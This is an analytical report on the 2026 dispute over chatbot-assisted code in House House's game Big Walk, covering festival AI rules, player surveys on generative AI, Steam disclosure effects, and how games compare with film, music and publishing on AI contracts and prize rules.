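*Big Walk*, in which friends explore an island and solve puzzles together, came out in August 2026 to excellent reviews. It was made by House House, a small Melbourne studio that became famous for *Untitled Goose Game*. Parrish (2026) writes in *A Big Talk About Big Walk's AI Fallout* that the game was probably a contender for the IGF's top award, the Seumas McNally Grand Prize.

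The jurors' statement didn't name *Big Walk*, but people involved in the judging soon did. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London and one of this year's judges, said in Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026) that most games get four or five comments in the private discussion, while *Big Walk* had about 150. LeBlanc's *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code* (2026) called the game a reason for the jurors' stance. Barlow said it "was not the impetus", because many other entries had used AI far more heavily, and called it a "tricky edge case". These accounts are compatible, since the rise in AI entries explains why the jurors wanted a rule, and *Big Walk* would have shown them how much they disagreed about one.

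House House explained on its website that near the end of development, its programmers had used chatbots to research difficult bugs and had sometimes copied and modified snippets from the replies. The studio estimated that "well under 0.1%" of the game's code had anything to do with this, and said it had used generative AI for nothing else.

Its example was a problem with shadows. A game engine has to consider objects that the player can't see, because a tree behind the camera can still cast a shadow into view. A distant tree can't do this at noon, but it can at sunset. The engine, Unity, could ignore distant objects in front of the camera but not behind it, so it processed everything behind the player, however far away. The game ran 50% slower for about 20 seconds at each sunrise and sunset. The programmers studied Unity's code and found no solution. An engineer at Unity asked colleagues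 and concluded that what the programmers wanted wasn't possible. A chatbot gave them several useless answers and then one that worked after they had modified it extensively. The fix was about ten lines of code.

House House offered those ten lines only as an example, but some reports, including *How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI* (Marshall, 2026), treated them as the total. If the game has 200,000 lines of code, 0.1% would be 200 lines, so "well under 0.1%" could mean several such fixes, though still very little code.

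The studio apologised that its use of chatbots might not meet the standards of people trying to limit AI's harm to games, and called its lack of an internal AI policy "a failure". It also worried that even a disclosure like its own might make the technology seem normal or inevitable.

### Refunds, reviews and the festival's position

Jay reported that players demanded refunds however long they had played, and that hundreds of negative reviews appeared on Steam within hours. GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* also reported refunds, but nobody seems to have published a count. Demonxz95 found that more than half of the new Steam reviews were positive even on the day of the disclosure. The reviews later recovered, according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics*. In that article, a former lead developer of the Gears of War series says the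 critics "need to get over themselves".

The streamer Nick Reineke, who doesn't cover games that use AI, accused House House of "knowingly lying about AI disclosure". The studio doesn't seem to have lied, since Steam doesn't ask about code or chatbots and the studio had told the festival. But it had kept the information from players for three months after release. Parrish thought that many people would have accepted the same disclosure if they had seen it before buying, and that the lack of choice felt worse than the use of AI.

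Some of the anger came from House House's reputation. Less than four weeks earlier, the studio had announced that it wouldn't release *Big Walk* on Xbox, in support of a Palestinian-led boycott (Santos, 2026, *The Big Walk to the middle-ground*). Critics called it hypocritical to take a stand on the boycott but not on AI. This is a weak argument, since a small studio can't have a worked-out position on everything, but it explains why players felt let down by House House in particular.

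The festival approved the release of the jurors' statement but did not adopt its position. It has told jurors that they may vote according to their own tastes and values. According to *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026), the festival had announced no disqualification as of 1 December, so reports that it had disqualified *Big Walk* were wrong. The game can still win if enough of the other jurors like it.

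### What programmers say about AI-written code

Kerr (2026) published programmers' views on the dispute in *Game developers discuss the Big Walk controversy* the day after the studio's disclosure. Its subtitle describes AI as anything from "a problematic accelerant" to "something to be shunned forever". The judges were split along similar lines. Cook wrote that many would have accepted a ban on AI art or music, but felt strongly that AI code is now the norm and that the festival couldn't or shouldn't ban it. Cook thought most of their reasons were poor and complained that some judges had used technical language to intimidate others.

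People who accept AI code say it's hard to avoid. Santos, who talks to a lot of developers, wrote that anyone trying to use no generative AI has to avoid it in almost every program. John Walker, Parrish's colleague at the games site Kotaku, hates the practice but believes that nearly all the games the staff loved in 2026 had used language models for some of their code. He suspected that *Big Walk* had used them about the least. Another colleague, Carolyn Petit, replied that if everyone does it, that is exactly why people need to say no clearly.

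House House's shadow problem is close to the best case for AI-written code. The programmers had already tried to solve it themselves and had asked an expert. They could easily test the answer by checking whether the game still slowed down at sunset, and players would never see the code. However, Parrish noted that people on social media had apparently solved the same problem without AI. That is easier once a famous game has drawn thousands of programmers to the problem, but it suggests that the chatbot wasn't the only way to solve it.

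Whether a ban should treat code like art depends partly on what each contributes to a game. The style of code rarely matters to its readers, and two different fixes for the shadows would look identical to the player. But code also determines how high a character jumps and how long it hangs in the air. Much of the comedy of *Untitled Goose Game* comes from the way the goose moves and grabs things. If a chatbot had decided that, it would have shaped the game far more than a newspaper texture that players walk past. A ban on all AI art but no AI code would therefore allow some uses that affect a game more than some it forbids.

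Programmers have also long published code under open-source licences and answered strangers' questions on forums, where copying a few lines from an answer is ordinary practice. So they have less to complain about than artists, most of whom never gave anyone permission to copy their pictures. But many open-source licences require credit, which a chatbot trained on the code doesn't normally give. The jurors mention this when they object to training on past work without its creators' consent.

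Jobs are a better reason for including code, since AI already seems to have reduced the need for junior programmers in Turkey. Someone who opposes AI art because it replaces artists has no obvious reason to ignore this. Most programmers in GDC's survey were also negative about generative AI, so the survey doesn't suggest that they want an exemption.

The jurors are right that code doesn't deserve a blanket exemption, but that doesn't make using AI to fix ten lines of code as serious as using it to generate a cast of characters. In their statement, they list harms without considering how much of each a particular use causes, and many of their critics disagree with them on this point.

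### Whether anyone can check a total ban

Players found the newspaper texture in *Expedition 33* by looking at it, but nobody could have found the chatbot's contribution to *Big Walk* that way. Even a juror with the source code couldn't have identified it, because the programmers had rewritten it and good code for a given problem often looks similar whoever wrote it. A festival can therefore partly check a ban on AI art, but it has to trust developers about code.

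It would also have to trust them about AI use they may not remember. Google often places an AI-generated summary above its search results, so a programmer who looks up an error message may use generative AI without meaning to. Read literally, "in any capacity" covers this. In the thread *Can we just ban AI content on IFComp?*, on a forum for makers of text games, one member points out that procedural text generation has always been part of the form, so a ban has to distinguish generative models from phrases that vary at random.

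It is easy to underestimate how many games a total ban would exclude. GDC found that fewer than a third of indie developers use generative AI at work. If the share is 30% and each person decides independently, only 17% of five-person teams (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17) and 3% of ten-person teams would have no users. The real shares of teams without users must be higher, because people who object to AI tend to work together and some studios forbid it. But many teams that consider themselves AI-free probably have at least one member who has asked a chatbot about a bug.

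Bans also encourage people to look for offenders, and people sometimes accuse the wrong studio. A small studio can struggle to prove that it didn't use AI. An earlier version of The Escapist's article suggested that *Blue Prince* had also used generative AI. The game's publisher, Raw Fury, replied that people had made the whole game, and the site apologised.

Cook accepts that people could easily break a ban without anyone noticing, but still favours having one. Cook runs PROCJAM, an event for people who make things that generate things, and it doesn't allow generative AI. Cook thinks a rule shows outsiders what a community stands for and gives members something to point to when somebody breaks it. It also makes cheating riskier, since a studio caught hiding its AI use has more to lose if it also broke a written rule.

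This is a good defence of bans in a group that mostly agrees. PROCJAM's participants can take their entries elsewhere, and no careers depend on the result. The IGF is different because it charges developers to enter and its prizes can establish a studio's reputation. Cook doesn't claim otherwise, and thinks the festival no longer has a single coherent community.

### Whether a ban punishes honesty

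A studio that declared a ten-line chatbot fix to the IGF could lose the votes of 19 jurors and face a week of abuse, while one that made the same fix and said nothing could go undetected. The narrative designer Bruno Diaz, who confirmed that *Big Walk* was the game under discussion, pointed out the irony that jurors knew about the chatbots only because House House had followed the festival's guidelines. Jay, a critic of the pledge, called the reaction "deranged".

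It isn't clear that House House had to declare its AI use. The studio described the declaration as "a suggested part" of its entry, while Cook wrote that the festival required one for any use of AI. According to Cook, a huge number of this year's entries declared AI use, including some by prominent indie developers who haven't told the public. Their names could leak, and after the dispute over Big Walk they have good reason to say less next time.

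Cook replies that if the festival had had a rule against chatbot use, House House probably wouldn't have risked hiding it. That may be true of House House, which clearly cares what its peers think, but it's less likely of a team that doesn't. A team that had used a chatbot and decided to enter only after finishing its game would have to stay out or keep quiet, because its programmers couldn't unlearn the chatbot's answers.

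Sandfall told the Indie Game Awards that it had used no generative AI, and lost its prizes after admitting that it had. House House told the festival the truth about its use. A rule against any use treats both studios the same, whereas a rule that took prizes away for false declarations would have penalized Sandfall but not House House, and would make honesty the safer choice.

A festival that depends on honest declarations needs to keep the penalty for a small admission low. Golf relies on players to report many of their own mistakes, and the penalty for most of them is only a stroke or two. Few golfers would admit to brushing a leaf if it meant losing the tournament.

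The jurors left some room for people who change their minds, although under the pledge an apology doesn't win back any votes. In their statement, they express solidarity with those who have "experimented with these tools in the past" but now think them harmful, which is similar to how House House describes itself. The narrative designer Damon Reece, quoted by Smith (2026) in *The Lie-In*, likewise wrote that "the callout is not the end goal" and wanted people to have the chance to improve.

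### Why the jurors won't accept a small amount

In their statement, the jurors reject the natural compromise of allowing a little AI. They argue that the harm doesn't depend on what AI makes, and that developers should resist what the industry calls inevitable. Hawking objected to small exceptions most directly, calling "we just asked ChatGPT a question" the thin end of a very thick wedge. If a festival allows 0.1% this year, an entrant with 1% will ask next year why that is so different, and the jurors will have no principled answer.

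There is some evidence for this. Valve's disclosure form covered AI-generated code in 2024 but no longer did two years later. An exception for bug fixes could grow in the same way, because programmers can describe much of their work as fixing something. Cook also defends the jurors against the charge of extremism. The festival asked people to decide for themselves where to draw the line, and the jurors did so.

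But even a total ban has a threshold, set by its definition of generative AI. Somebody still has to decide whether it covers search summaries, automatic translation of a bug report and code completion that finishes a variable name. These cases will become more common as companies add AI to more software. A total ban may weaken faster than a narrower one, because people stop taking a rule seriously once they realise that almost everyone has broken it.

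The harm also depends on how much AI is used. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A thousand such prompts would use 240 watt-hours, less than a gaming PC drawing 300 watts uses in an hour. Long reasoning tasks take much more, and the figure leaves out training, but *Big Walk*'s players have surely used far more power than the chatbots its makers used. The jurors could reply that they object to an industry and not to a few prompts, and that refusing prizes is one of the few ways they can push back. That is a reasonable argument for a boycott, but as with other boycotts, whether a game is penalized may have little to do with how much harm its makers did.

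Brendan Keogh, an academic and critic whom Smith also quotes, doubts that generative AI is uniquely evil and sees it as another case of the contradictions that new technology has always had under capitalism, with larger benefits and larger harms. Someone who takes this view could still oppose how companies use AI, but would have less reason to treat any contact with it as disqualifying.

### Other rules a festival could adopt

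The table shows how several possible rules would have treated the two games, assuming that both studios had answered honestly.

| Rule | *Expedition 33* | *Big Walk* | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI in development | Excluded | Excluded | Organisers can't check code or research |
| No AI-made art, sound or text in the game | Excluded at release, allowed after the update | Allowed | An entirely AI-coded game could win |
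| AI output below a set share | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody knows how to measure it |
| Declaration, with each juror free to decide | Up to the jurors | Up to the jurors | Entrants can't predict their chances |
| Separate category for games with AI | Moved | Moved | The category carries a stigma |

A limit on the share of a game made with AI would be the worst of these options, though it looks precise. Lines of code, textures and voice lines have no common unit, and a studio could lower its percentage by adding more handmade scenery.

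Limits on specific uses of AI are easier to apply. Cook found many judges willing to ban generated art and music, though others were angry at the idea of banning even those. Players can help catch violations. The rule should cover forgotten placeholders, for example by letting a studio replace one within a week of learning about it. A festival could close the gap for AI-coded games by asking who designed the rules of play and how they work. A developer should be able to explain this in an interview.

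The IGF now requires developers to declare AI use, at least by Cook's account, but it runs the system badly. Developers pay to enter without knowing that about a third of the judging pool will abstain from considering a game that declares any AI. Cook, one of those judges, thinks this is unfair to the entrants. The festival could publish that figure before developers pay. It could also ask separately about art, writing, sound, code and research, so that a juror who objects only to generated art wouldn't have to guess what "yes" means. A forum thread on the Interactive Fiction Competition suggests that this kind of rule can work quietly. The competition introduced an AI rule in 2024, apparently short of a ban since members were still asking for one, and a participant recalled that it "wasn't very eventful".

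A separate category for games with AI would probably fail. Studios that consider their AI use trivial wouldn't want to compete there, and studios with strong games would hide their AI use to stay in the main contest. It could also become the larger category, since about half of new Steam games already disclose AI content. It would work better for a festival to offer an extra prize for games made without generative AI, which studios would choose to enter by signing a statement that they qualify. *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI* (Grayson, 2026) shows that there is already a pool of candidates. The prize would still depend on trust, but a studio like House House could tell the truth and not enter.

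The IGF's most workable choice is probably to ban generated art, voices, music and writing in the finished game, require developers to declare any other AI use in detail, and withdraw any prize won with a false declaration. No rule could stop jurors who object to AI code from voting against games that use it. Cook expects any clear policy, strict or lenient, to alienate about a third of the judges, but the festival would at least lose them before developers had paid to enter.

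## How players' attitudes compare with those of film and music audiences

Surveys differ widely on how many players object to generative AI. In one from late 2025, 85% of players opposed its use in games, while in others between 19% and 31% were critical. When the data company Luminate asked Americans in 2026 about generative AI in several media, they objected least to its use in video games. Games that disclose AI use on Steam get fewer and worse reviews, but nobody has shown how much of this is due to the disclosure.

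### The players who dislike it most

The research company Quantic Foundry (2025) runs a free five-minute quiz that tells people what motivates them to play games. From October to December 2025 it invited people who had just seen their results to answer more questions, some of them about generative AI, and 1,799 did. They rated their attitude to the use of generative AI in video games on a scale with a neutral midpoint. Of these players, 85% were below neutral and 63% chose the most negative option. (Some news sites reported that nearly two million people took part, but that is roughly how many have ever taken the quiz.)

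In Quantic Foundry's 2024 survey of game features, 79% of respondents were negative about blockchain games, but 46% were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. In its late 2025 survey on AI, 77% were negative about AI-generated quests and 83% about AI-generated dialogue. Some of that rise could come from the change of survey, because a set of questions about AI may remind people of the controversy more than one item in a list of features would. But it would be surprising if that accounted for 30 points.

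Women and non-binary players were about 25–30% more likely than men to pick the most negative option. Positive attitudes were least common among the youngest players, at 3% of those aged 13 to 17, compared with 7% at 18 to 24 and 22% at 45 and over.

What people enjoy in games mattered much less. People who like levelling up and unlocking stronger skills were slightly more positive about generative AI, and people who care about story or customisation were slightly more negative. The strongest of these correlations was 0.15, which explains only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

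Players were most negative about using AI for artwork, music, sound effects, story and dialogue. They objected least to using it to adjust a game's difficulty to suit the player, but half still opposed this, while 26% were positive and 24% neutral. Games have adjusted their difficulty with scripted rules for decades, so some of these players were probably reacting to the words "generative AI" more than to the feature.

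### Surveys in which most players don't mind

The market research firm Circana asked American players in December 2025 how they would feel about a game that used generative AI for things like art, dialogue or music. According to Outlook Respawn's *Do Gamers Care About GenAI?*, just over 25% would be less likely to buy it or would refuse to, up from about 22% in March 2024. Fewer than 10% would be more interested. More than half were neutral, according to theGeek's *Most Players Do Not Care Much About Generative AI in Video Games*. Circana analyst Mat Piscatella called the opponents "a vocal minority".

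MIDiA Research, which studies the entertainment business, found even less hostility, with 60% of gamers neutral "as long as the game is good".

Carless's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* describes a summer 2026 survey that asked roughly 3,800 Steam players how they felt about buying games with an AI disclosure. According to Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game*, 23.4% had no problem at all, 19.6% were fine with it, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% weren't "super keen" and 8% would never buy such a game.

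| Survey | Who answered | Question | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry | 1,799 people who took a quiz on gaming | Attitude to AI in games | 85% | 15% neutral or positive |
| Circana | US players | Buying a game that uses AI | Just over 25% | Over 50% neutral, under 10% positive, the rest unsure |
| MIDiA Research | Gamers | View of AI in games | 19% | 60% neutral, 20% positive |
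| Carless | About 3,800 committed Steam players | Buying a game with an AI disclosure | 31% | 26% neutral, 43% positive |

### Why the answers differ so much

Quantic Foundry's respondents had sought out a quiz about their taste in games and then chose to answer more questions, while Circana's probably included many people for whom games are a minor pastime. Another Circana survey, reported in Video Games Chronicle's *More than 60% of US game players only buy two games*, found that 63% of American players buy two games or fewer a year and only 4% buy more than one a month. Some of the infrequent buyers may never have seen a Steam disclosure.

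But enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation. Carless's respondents were more committed than the average Steam user, and 44% claimed to read AI disclosures in detail. They are also PC gamers, whom Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) called "obstinately hostile". Yet fewer than a third of them were negative, possibly because Carless found them through giveaways, which attract people who want free games whatever they think of AI. Quantic Foundry's respondents had already received their quiz results, so those who carried on presumably enjoy giving opinions about games.

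The surveys also asked different questions. Quantic Foundry asked what people think of generative AI in games, while Circana and Carless asked about buying. People can disapprove of how a product is made and still buy it. In Carless's survey, only about a quarter of those who disliked AI disclosures (8% out of 31%) said they would never buy a game that had one.

MIDiA Research's neutral answer was "neutral as long as the game is good". A player who thinks AI art makes games worse could truthfully choose it, because they wouldn't consider a game with AI art good. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how many people don't care.

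Players who tolerate AI may still want to know about it. Valve no longer requires developers to disclose the use of coding assistants, but 56% of respondents to Carless's survey said developers should, while 8% said they should not. 17% believed that developers fully disclose the AI pictures and sound in their games. About half of the 2,100 usable answers on acceptable uses of AI accepted some uses but not others. Coding was the accepted use mentioned most often, with 239 mentions, ahead of prototypes and placeholders with 119.

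Circana's figure of about one in four is the best guide to how many American players might buy differently because of AI. Quantic Foundry's 85% better reflects the views of people who write long forum posts about games.

### Games compared with film, television and music

Those surveys covered only games, so they can't show whether players' attitudes are unusual. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) covers several media in one survey. Respondents said whether the use of AI would make them more or less interested in a song, film, game and so on. Luminate calculated net interest as the percentage who would be more interested minus the percentage who would be less interested.

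Interspace Music's *Luminate Study* reports that 28% of people were more interested in music if it was AI-generated and 38% were less interested, a net interest of −10. Results for films, television, podcasts and audiobooks were similar. People were most opposed to AI-written news and least opposed to AI in video games. Luminate attributes the lower opposition to AI in games to indifference, since 40% were neither more nor less interested in playing a game with AI-made characters, environments or dialogue, compared with about a third for the other media.

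This comparison may make players seem more indifferent to generative AI than they are. If Luminate put the games question to everyone, people who never play would naturally have answered "neither", because they have no reason to care what is in a game. Nearly everyone listens to music and watches films, so non-players would account for some of the extra indifference about games.

The questions also described different amounts of AI. A game with AI-made characters may still have rules, levels and music made by people, while an AI-generated song can be entirely AI. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) found that listeners and viewers were most uncomfortable when AI generated a whole work or replaced a human performance. A question about a song with an AI drum track might have got answers as mild as those for games. Even so, correcting for this difference would have to change the results a lot to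 make players the most hostile audience.

Age made much more difference than the medium. People aged 55 and over had strongly negative net interest in AI-assisted entertainment of every kind, including games, while those aged 13 to 17 were net positive about every medium. For music, net interest was +19 at ages 13 to 17 and −29 at 18 to 24, a gap of 48 points. The gap between these two groups was 58 points for AI-scripted films and television, and for AI-generated social media posts. Among people aged 25 to 44, net interest for music was −3.

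The reason opinion changes so much around the age of 18 is unclear. Perhaps people in their early twenties are looking for their first jobs and see AI as a competitor, in which case today's teenagers may change their minds in a few years. Or perhaps teenagers who grew up with chatbots will stay comfortable with them, and opposition will fade. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

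Luminate's results for teenagers are also hard to reconcile with Quantic Foundry's, in which only 3% of teenagers were positive about AI in games. Geography is unlikely to explain the gap, although Quantic Foundry's quiz is open to players worldwide. The gap probably exists because teenagers who seek out a quiz about their gaming motivations are very different from the many who play *Roblox* on a phone after school.

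### Whether an AI label costs a game sales

If people did what they say, a game on Steam that disclosed its use of generative AI would lose between 8% and 31% of its buyers. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, found a much bigger difference. Burton works for the data company Game Oracle and studied 9,879 paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025. Steam doesn't publish sales, so the study used the number of player reviews in the first month.

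The games with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews and those without one averaged seven, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game, Burton estimated that the AI games got about 53% fewer reviews than games without AI. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, the gap was larger for more accomplished developers, and AI made no difference to low-quality games.

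Even if every Steam player who dislikes AI disclosures refused to buy, sales would fall by 31%, not 53%. Lost sales could lead to further losses, because Steam gives more prominence to games that are already selling. But a more likely explanation is that games with AI differ from other games in ways that Burton couldn't measure. Notebookcheck mentions budget, marketing and polish.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of AI games and 30% of other games have no marketing, and a game without marketing gets a fifth as many reviews as it would with marketing. If a marketed game gets 100 reviews, the average AI game would get 36 and the average game without AI would get 76. AI games would then get 53% fewer reviews on average, even though neither the AI nor the label puts off any buyers in this example.

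Game Oracle tried to rule this out by calculating how strong a hidden factor would need to be to produce the gap. According to the passage PC Gamer quotes, the factor would have to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and cut reviews by 22%. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a factor that cuts reviews by 22% couldn't create a 53% gap even if every AI game had it and no other game did. The 22% may apply to each step on some scale, but then it's hard to judge how reassuring the calculation is.

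The gap seems real, since a larger count found a similar one. fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* covered about 53,600 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Games with an AI disclosure reached 100 reviews only about 55% as often as other games released in the same month, and this ratio had barely moved in two years. If buyers' dislike of the label were the main cause, the gap should have grown as opinion hardened, unless better AI tools were improving the games at the same time.

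fragwyz also compared 138 successful AI games with 400 that flopped. The successful ones were three times as likely to disclose AI voices (24% against 8%) or AI translation (18% against 6%), while the flops more often used AI for art. A studio that needs voices and several languages has probably made a bigger game, which again points to budget.

Some buyers in these studies never saw a label, because 22% of the AI games with significant revenue added their disclosure after release, according to fragwyz. The label is also a crude measure of AI use, since a game needs one even if only its trailer was made with AI.

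### What the reviews complain about

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* analyzed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews and found that 68.4% of reviewers recommended games with an AI disclosure, compared with 86.3% for games with procedural generation. The gap was smaller for games still in development and among reviewers who had played for at least two hours, but much larger for free games. The odds of a recommendation were still 37% lower for games with an AI disclosure after adjusting for price, development status and playing time.

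Procedurally generated games set a high bar for comparison, though. Players apply the "procedural generation" tag themselves, often to games in genres such as the roguelike, where random levels are the main attraction. Developers have to declare AI even when it adds little to the game.

Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and just under half of those recommended the game, compared with 68.4% of all reviews of AI games. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the overall rate only to 69.3%, so they account for less than one point of the 18-point gap. The rest of the gap comes from reviewers who disliked the AI without mentioning it or thought the games were worse for other reasons.

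*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) compared the wording of positive and negative reviews. Words such as "AI", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy" appeared at a rate of 22.3% in negative reviews of games with an AI disclosure and 17.2% in negative reviews of games without one. The second group had only 19 games, so the true difference could easily be zero. These words may also not be objections to AI, because players were calling games lazy long before generative AI.

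The choice of comparison games can also create a gap by itself. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that AI games scored 11.9 points lower than a control group, but rejects this as evidence about AI. Every game in the control group scored above 80%, with a median of 97.8%, so the AI games were compared only with highly rated games.

Valve could measure the label's effect on sales by showing it to a random subset of shoppers, but nobody outside the company can run that test. The next best evidence might be the disclosures that developers added after release, especially the many that appeared around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rule. Developers added those because of a deadline rather than a scandal, so a sudden drop in sales would be hard to attribute to anything but the label.

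*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, by Mahsa Bazzaz and Seth Cooper, describes a smaller experiment that tested beliefs about AI directly. People played short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without knowing whether a person or AI had made them. They guessed which levels were made by AI barely better than chance, but found levels less fun and more frustrating when they believed AI had made them. Prejudice could explain this, or players could have been annoyed by a level first and then concluded that AI had made it.

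Piscatella pointed to *Arc Raiders*, *Expedition 33* and *Crimson Desert* as proof that AI controversies don't stop a game from selling. These hits show that most buyers will accept some AI in a game they want, but not that the AI didn't hurt sales. The early buyers of *Crimson Desert* hadn't been told about the AI.

### More hostile, or only more visible

On this evidence, players as a whole are no more hostile to generative AI than film or music audiences, and in the United States they may be slightly less so. The most devoted players are very hostile, but equally devoted film and music fans may be too. There seems to be no equivalent survey of people keen enough to take a five-minute quiz about their taste in films or albums.

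Players have better ways to make their objections heard than film and music audiences. Steam buyers can leave a negative review, which lowers the score shown to later shoppers, and can get a refund if they have played for less than two hours. The AI disclosure also gives them something specific to object to. A listener who dislikes an AI song on a streaming service usually just skips it, which other listeners can't see.

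Some players use the thumbs-down as a protest. One reviewer quoted in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* called a game close to perfect but refused to recommend it because of AI artwork in the scenery. Reviews like this are rare, but other players can vote them to the top of the page, and journalists can quote them. After *Big Walk*'s chatbot use was disclosed, a few hundred negative reviews and an unknown number of refunds were enough to make news around the world.

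Much of the organised opposition comes from people who make games, such as unions and festival jurors, who are more negative about AI than the average player. They are often devoted players too, and they write for or talk to the same websites. This makes the opposition look larger among the public than it is, but it can still matter to studios. A small team selling a story-driven game on Steam depends on the kind of people who answered Quantic Foundry's survey, while the maker of a free puzzle game for phones can probably ignore them.

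## Whether games moved before film, music and publishing

The games industry came later than Hollywood to strikes and union contracts over AI, and later than the music industry to prize rules on AI. But it showed buyers AI labels before film, music or books did. Nobody has shown that games influenced the other media. The most likely case of such influence is a clause on strikes in Hollywood's 2026 actors' contract.

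DLA Piper has argued more than once that games moved first. Its 2025 article traced AI in games back to a checkers program that Christopher Strachey wrote in 1951. In *Lessons from the world of play* (October 2025), the firm called games "often a first mover" and said the same pattern was now reaching publishing and film. But a checkers program isn't generative AI, and by then Hollywood's screenwriters had been working under AI rules for almost two years.

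### The dates side by side

The table gives the earliest clear example of each step. There may be earlier ones among small prizes and little-known releases.

| Step | Games | Film and television | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike with AI as a main issue | July 2024 | May 2023 | None known | None known |
| Union contract with AI terms | January 2024 (one AI company), July 2025 (big publishers) | October 2023 | Spring 2024 | None known |
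| Label the public can see | January 2024 | None across the industry | June 2025 | January 2025, for human-written books |
| Prize rule | 2024 | April 2025 | June 2023 | August 2025 |
| Widely reported dispute over a released work | December 2022 | July 2021 | April 2023 | December 2022 |
| Latest figure for use | 40% of workers (November 2026) | No comparable figure | 34% of uploads to one service (November 2025) | 45% of authors in one survey (May 2025) |

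Film and television came first in three of the five dated steps, games in one and music in one. If the order were random, each of the four media would come first in 1.25 steps on average, so games came first about as often as expected by chance.

The count depends on definitions, but no reasonable choice of them puts games first in most rows. The 2021 dispute was about a synthetic voice, and if only AI pictures and text counted, games and books would tie for first. The steps also aren't independent, because a strike usually leads to a contract.

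### Strikes and contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike on 2 May 2023, and its members ratified a new contract on 9 October. Under the contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Most game developers have no such protection, and some employers require them to use AI.

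Film and television actors struck from 14 July to 9 November 2023. On 5 December they ratified a contract that required consent and pay for digital replicas. The vote was 78.33% to 21.67% on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA. Both unions also had grievances about streaming pay, so neither strike was only about AI. When the game actors' strike ended in 2025, a report carried by Michigan Public (2025) placed it in a larger wave of Hollywood labour action that began with the 2023 strike.

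The best evidence that games moved first is that SAG-AFTRA began negotiating with the game companies in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and several months before either Hollywood union began talks with the studios. In September 2023, 98.32% of voting members authorised a strike against the game companies. But the game actors didn't strike until July 2024, and they ratified their contract 19 months after the film actors ratified theirs.

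In music, SAG-AFTRA members approved a contract with the major record companies in spring 2024. Under the contract, a company needs a singer's consent, and has to pay, to release a song that uses a replica of the singer's voice. Most American authors are freelancers, and competition law generally prevents freelancers from bargaining collectively. In March 2023, the Authors Guild could therefore only recommend a clause against AI training for authors to request in their own contracts.

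### Hollywood's 2026 contract

On 4 June 2026, film and television actors approved their next contract, which runs until the end of June 2030. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that a strike had never seemed likely. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91.42% voted in favour, on a turnout of 19.25%.

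Its most contested part covers synthetic performers, which look like real people but aren't copies of anyone. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creators promoted her in 2025. The union was expected to ask producers to pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned for the role. In *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources told TheWrap that this "Tilly Tax" was unacceptable because the studios didn't want to write rules for something they weren't yet doing. TheWrap traces the 2023 impasse over AI to the same reluctance.

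The two sides settled on a procedure instead. Suppose a producer wants a synthetic performer to play a character who falls down a lift shaft. The producer has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic would bring "significant additional value" to the film. Avoiding danger to a stunt performer might count. The union can then ask why the producer doesn't use a digital replica of a stunt performer, who would have to consent and be paid. If they can't agree, an arbitrator can award damages greater than a human performer's fee. Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which would seriously inconvenience a production that has already booked its sets.

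The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so its strength will depend on the first few arbitrations. It is still much stronger than the game actors' contract, in which the companies only acknowledge that generative AI could affect employment.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several other changes. Replicas that the producer didn't create now have a minimum fee equal to a day performer's rate, whereas the game contract sets a minimum only for speech generated during play. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. Studios that are paid to license performances for training public AI systems must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal with it, but they don't have to share the money.

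### Prize rules in music and film

In June 2023 the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, ruled that only human creators could win. A song with AI elements remained eligible if people had made a meaningful contribution to the part being judged, so a person who wrote a song for an AI voice could win for songwriting but not for the performance. The rule predates the dispute over *Expedition 33* by more than two years, and it is more precise than the Indie Game Awards' ban on any game developed using generative AI.

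The Oscars adopted their first AI rule later, in April 2025. According to TechRadar's *The Oscars' new AI rule provides a tentative green light*, it followed criticism of *The Brutalist*, a Best Picture nominee whose makers had used AI to alter actors' performances and create architectural drawings. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* stated that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances" of a nomination. Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work.

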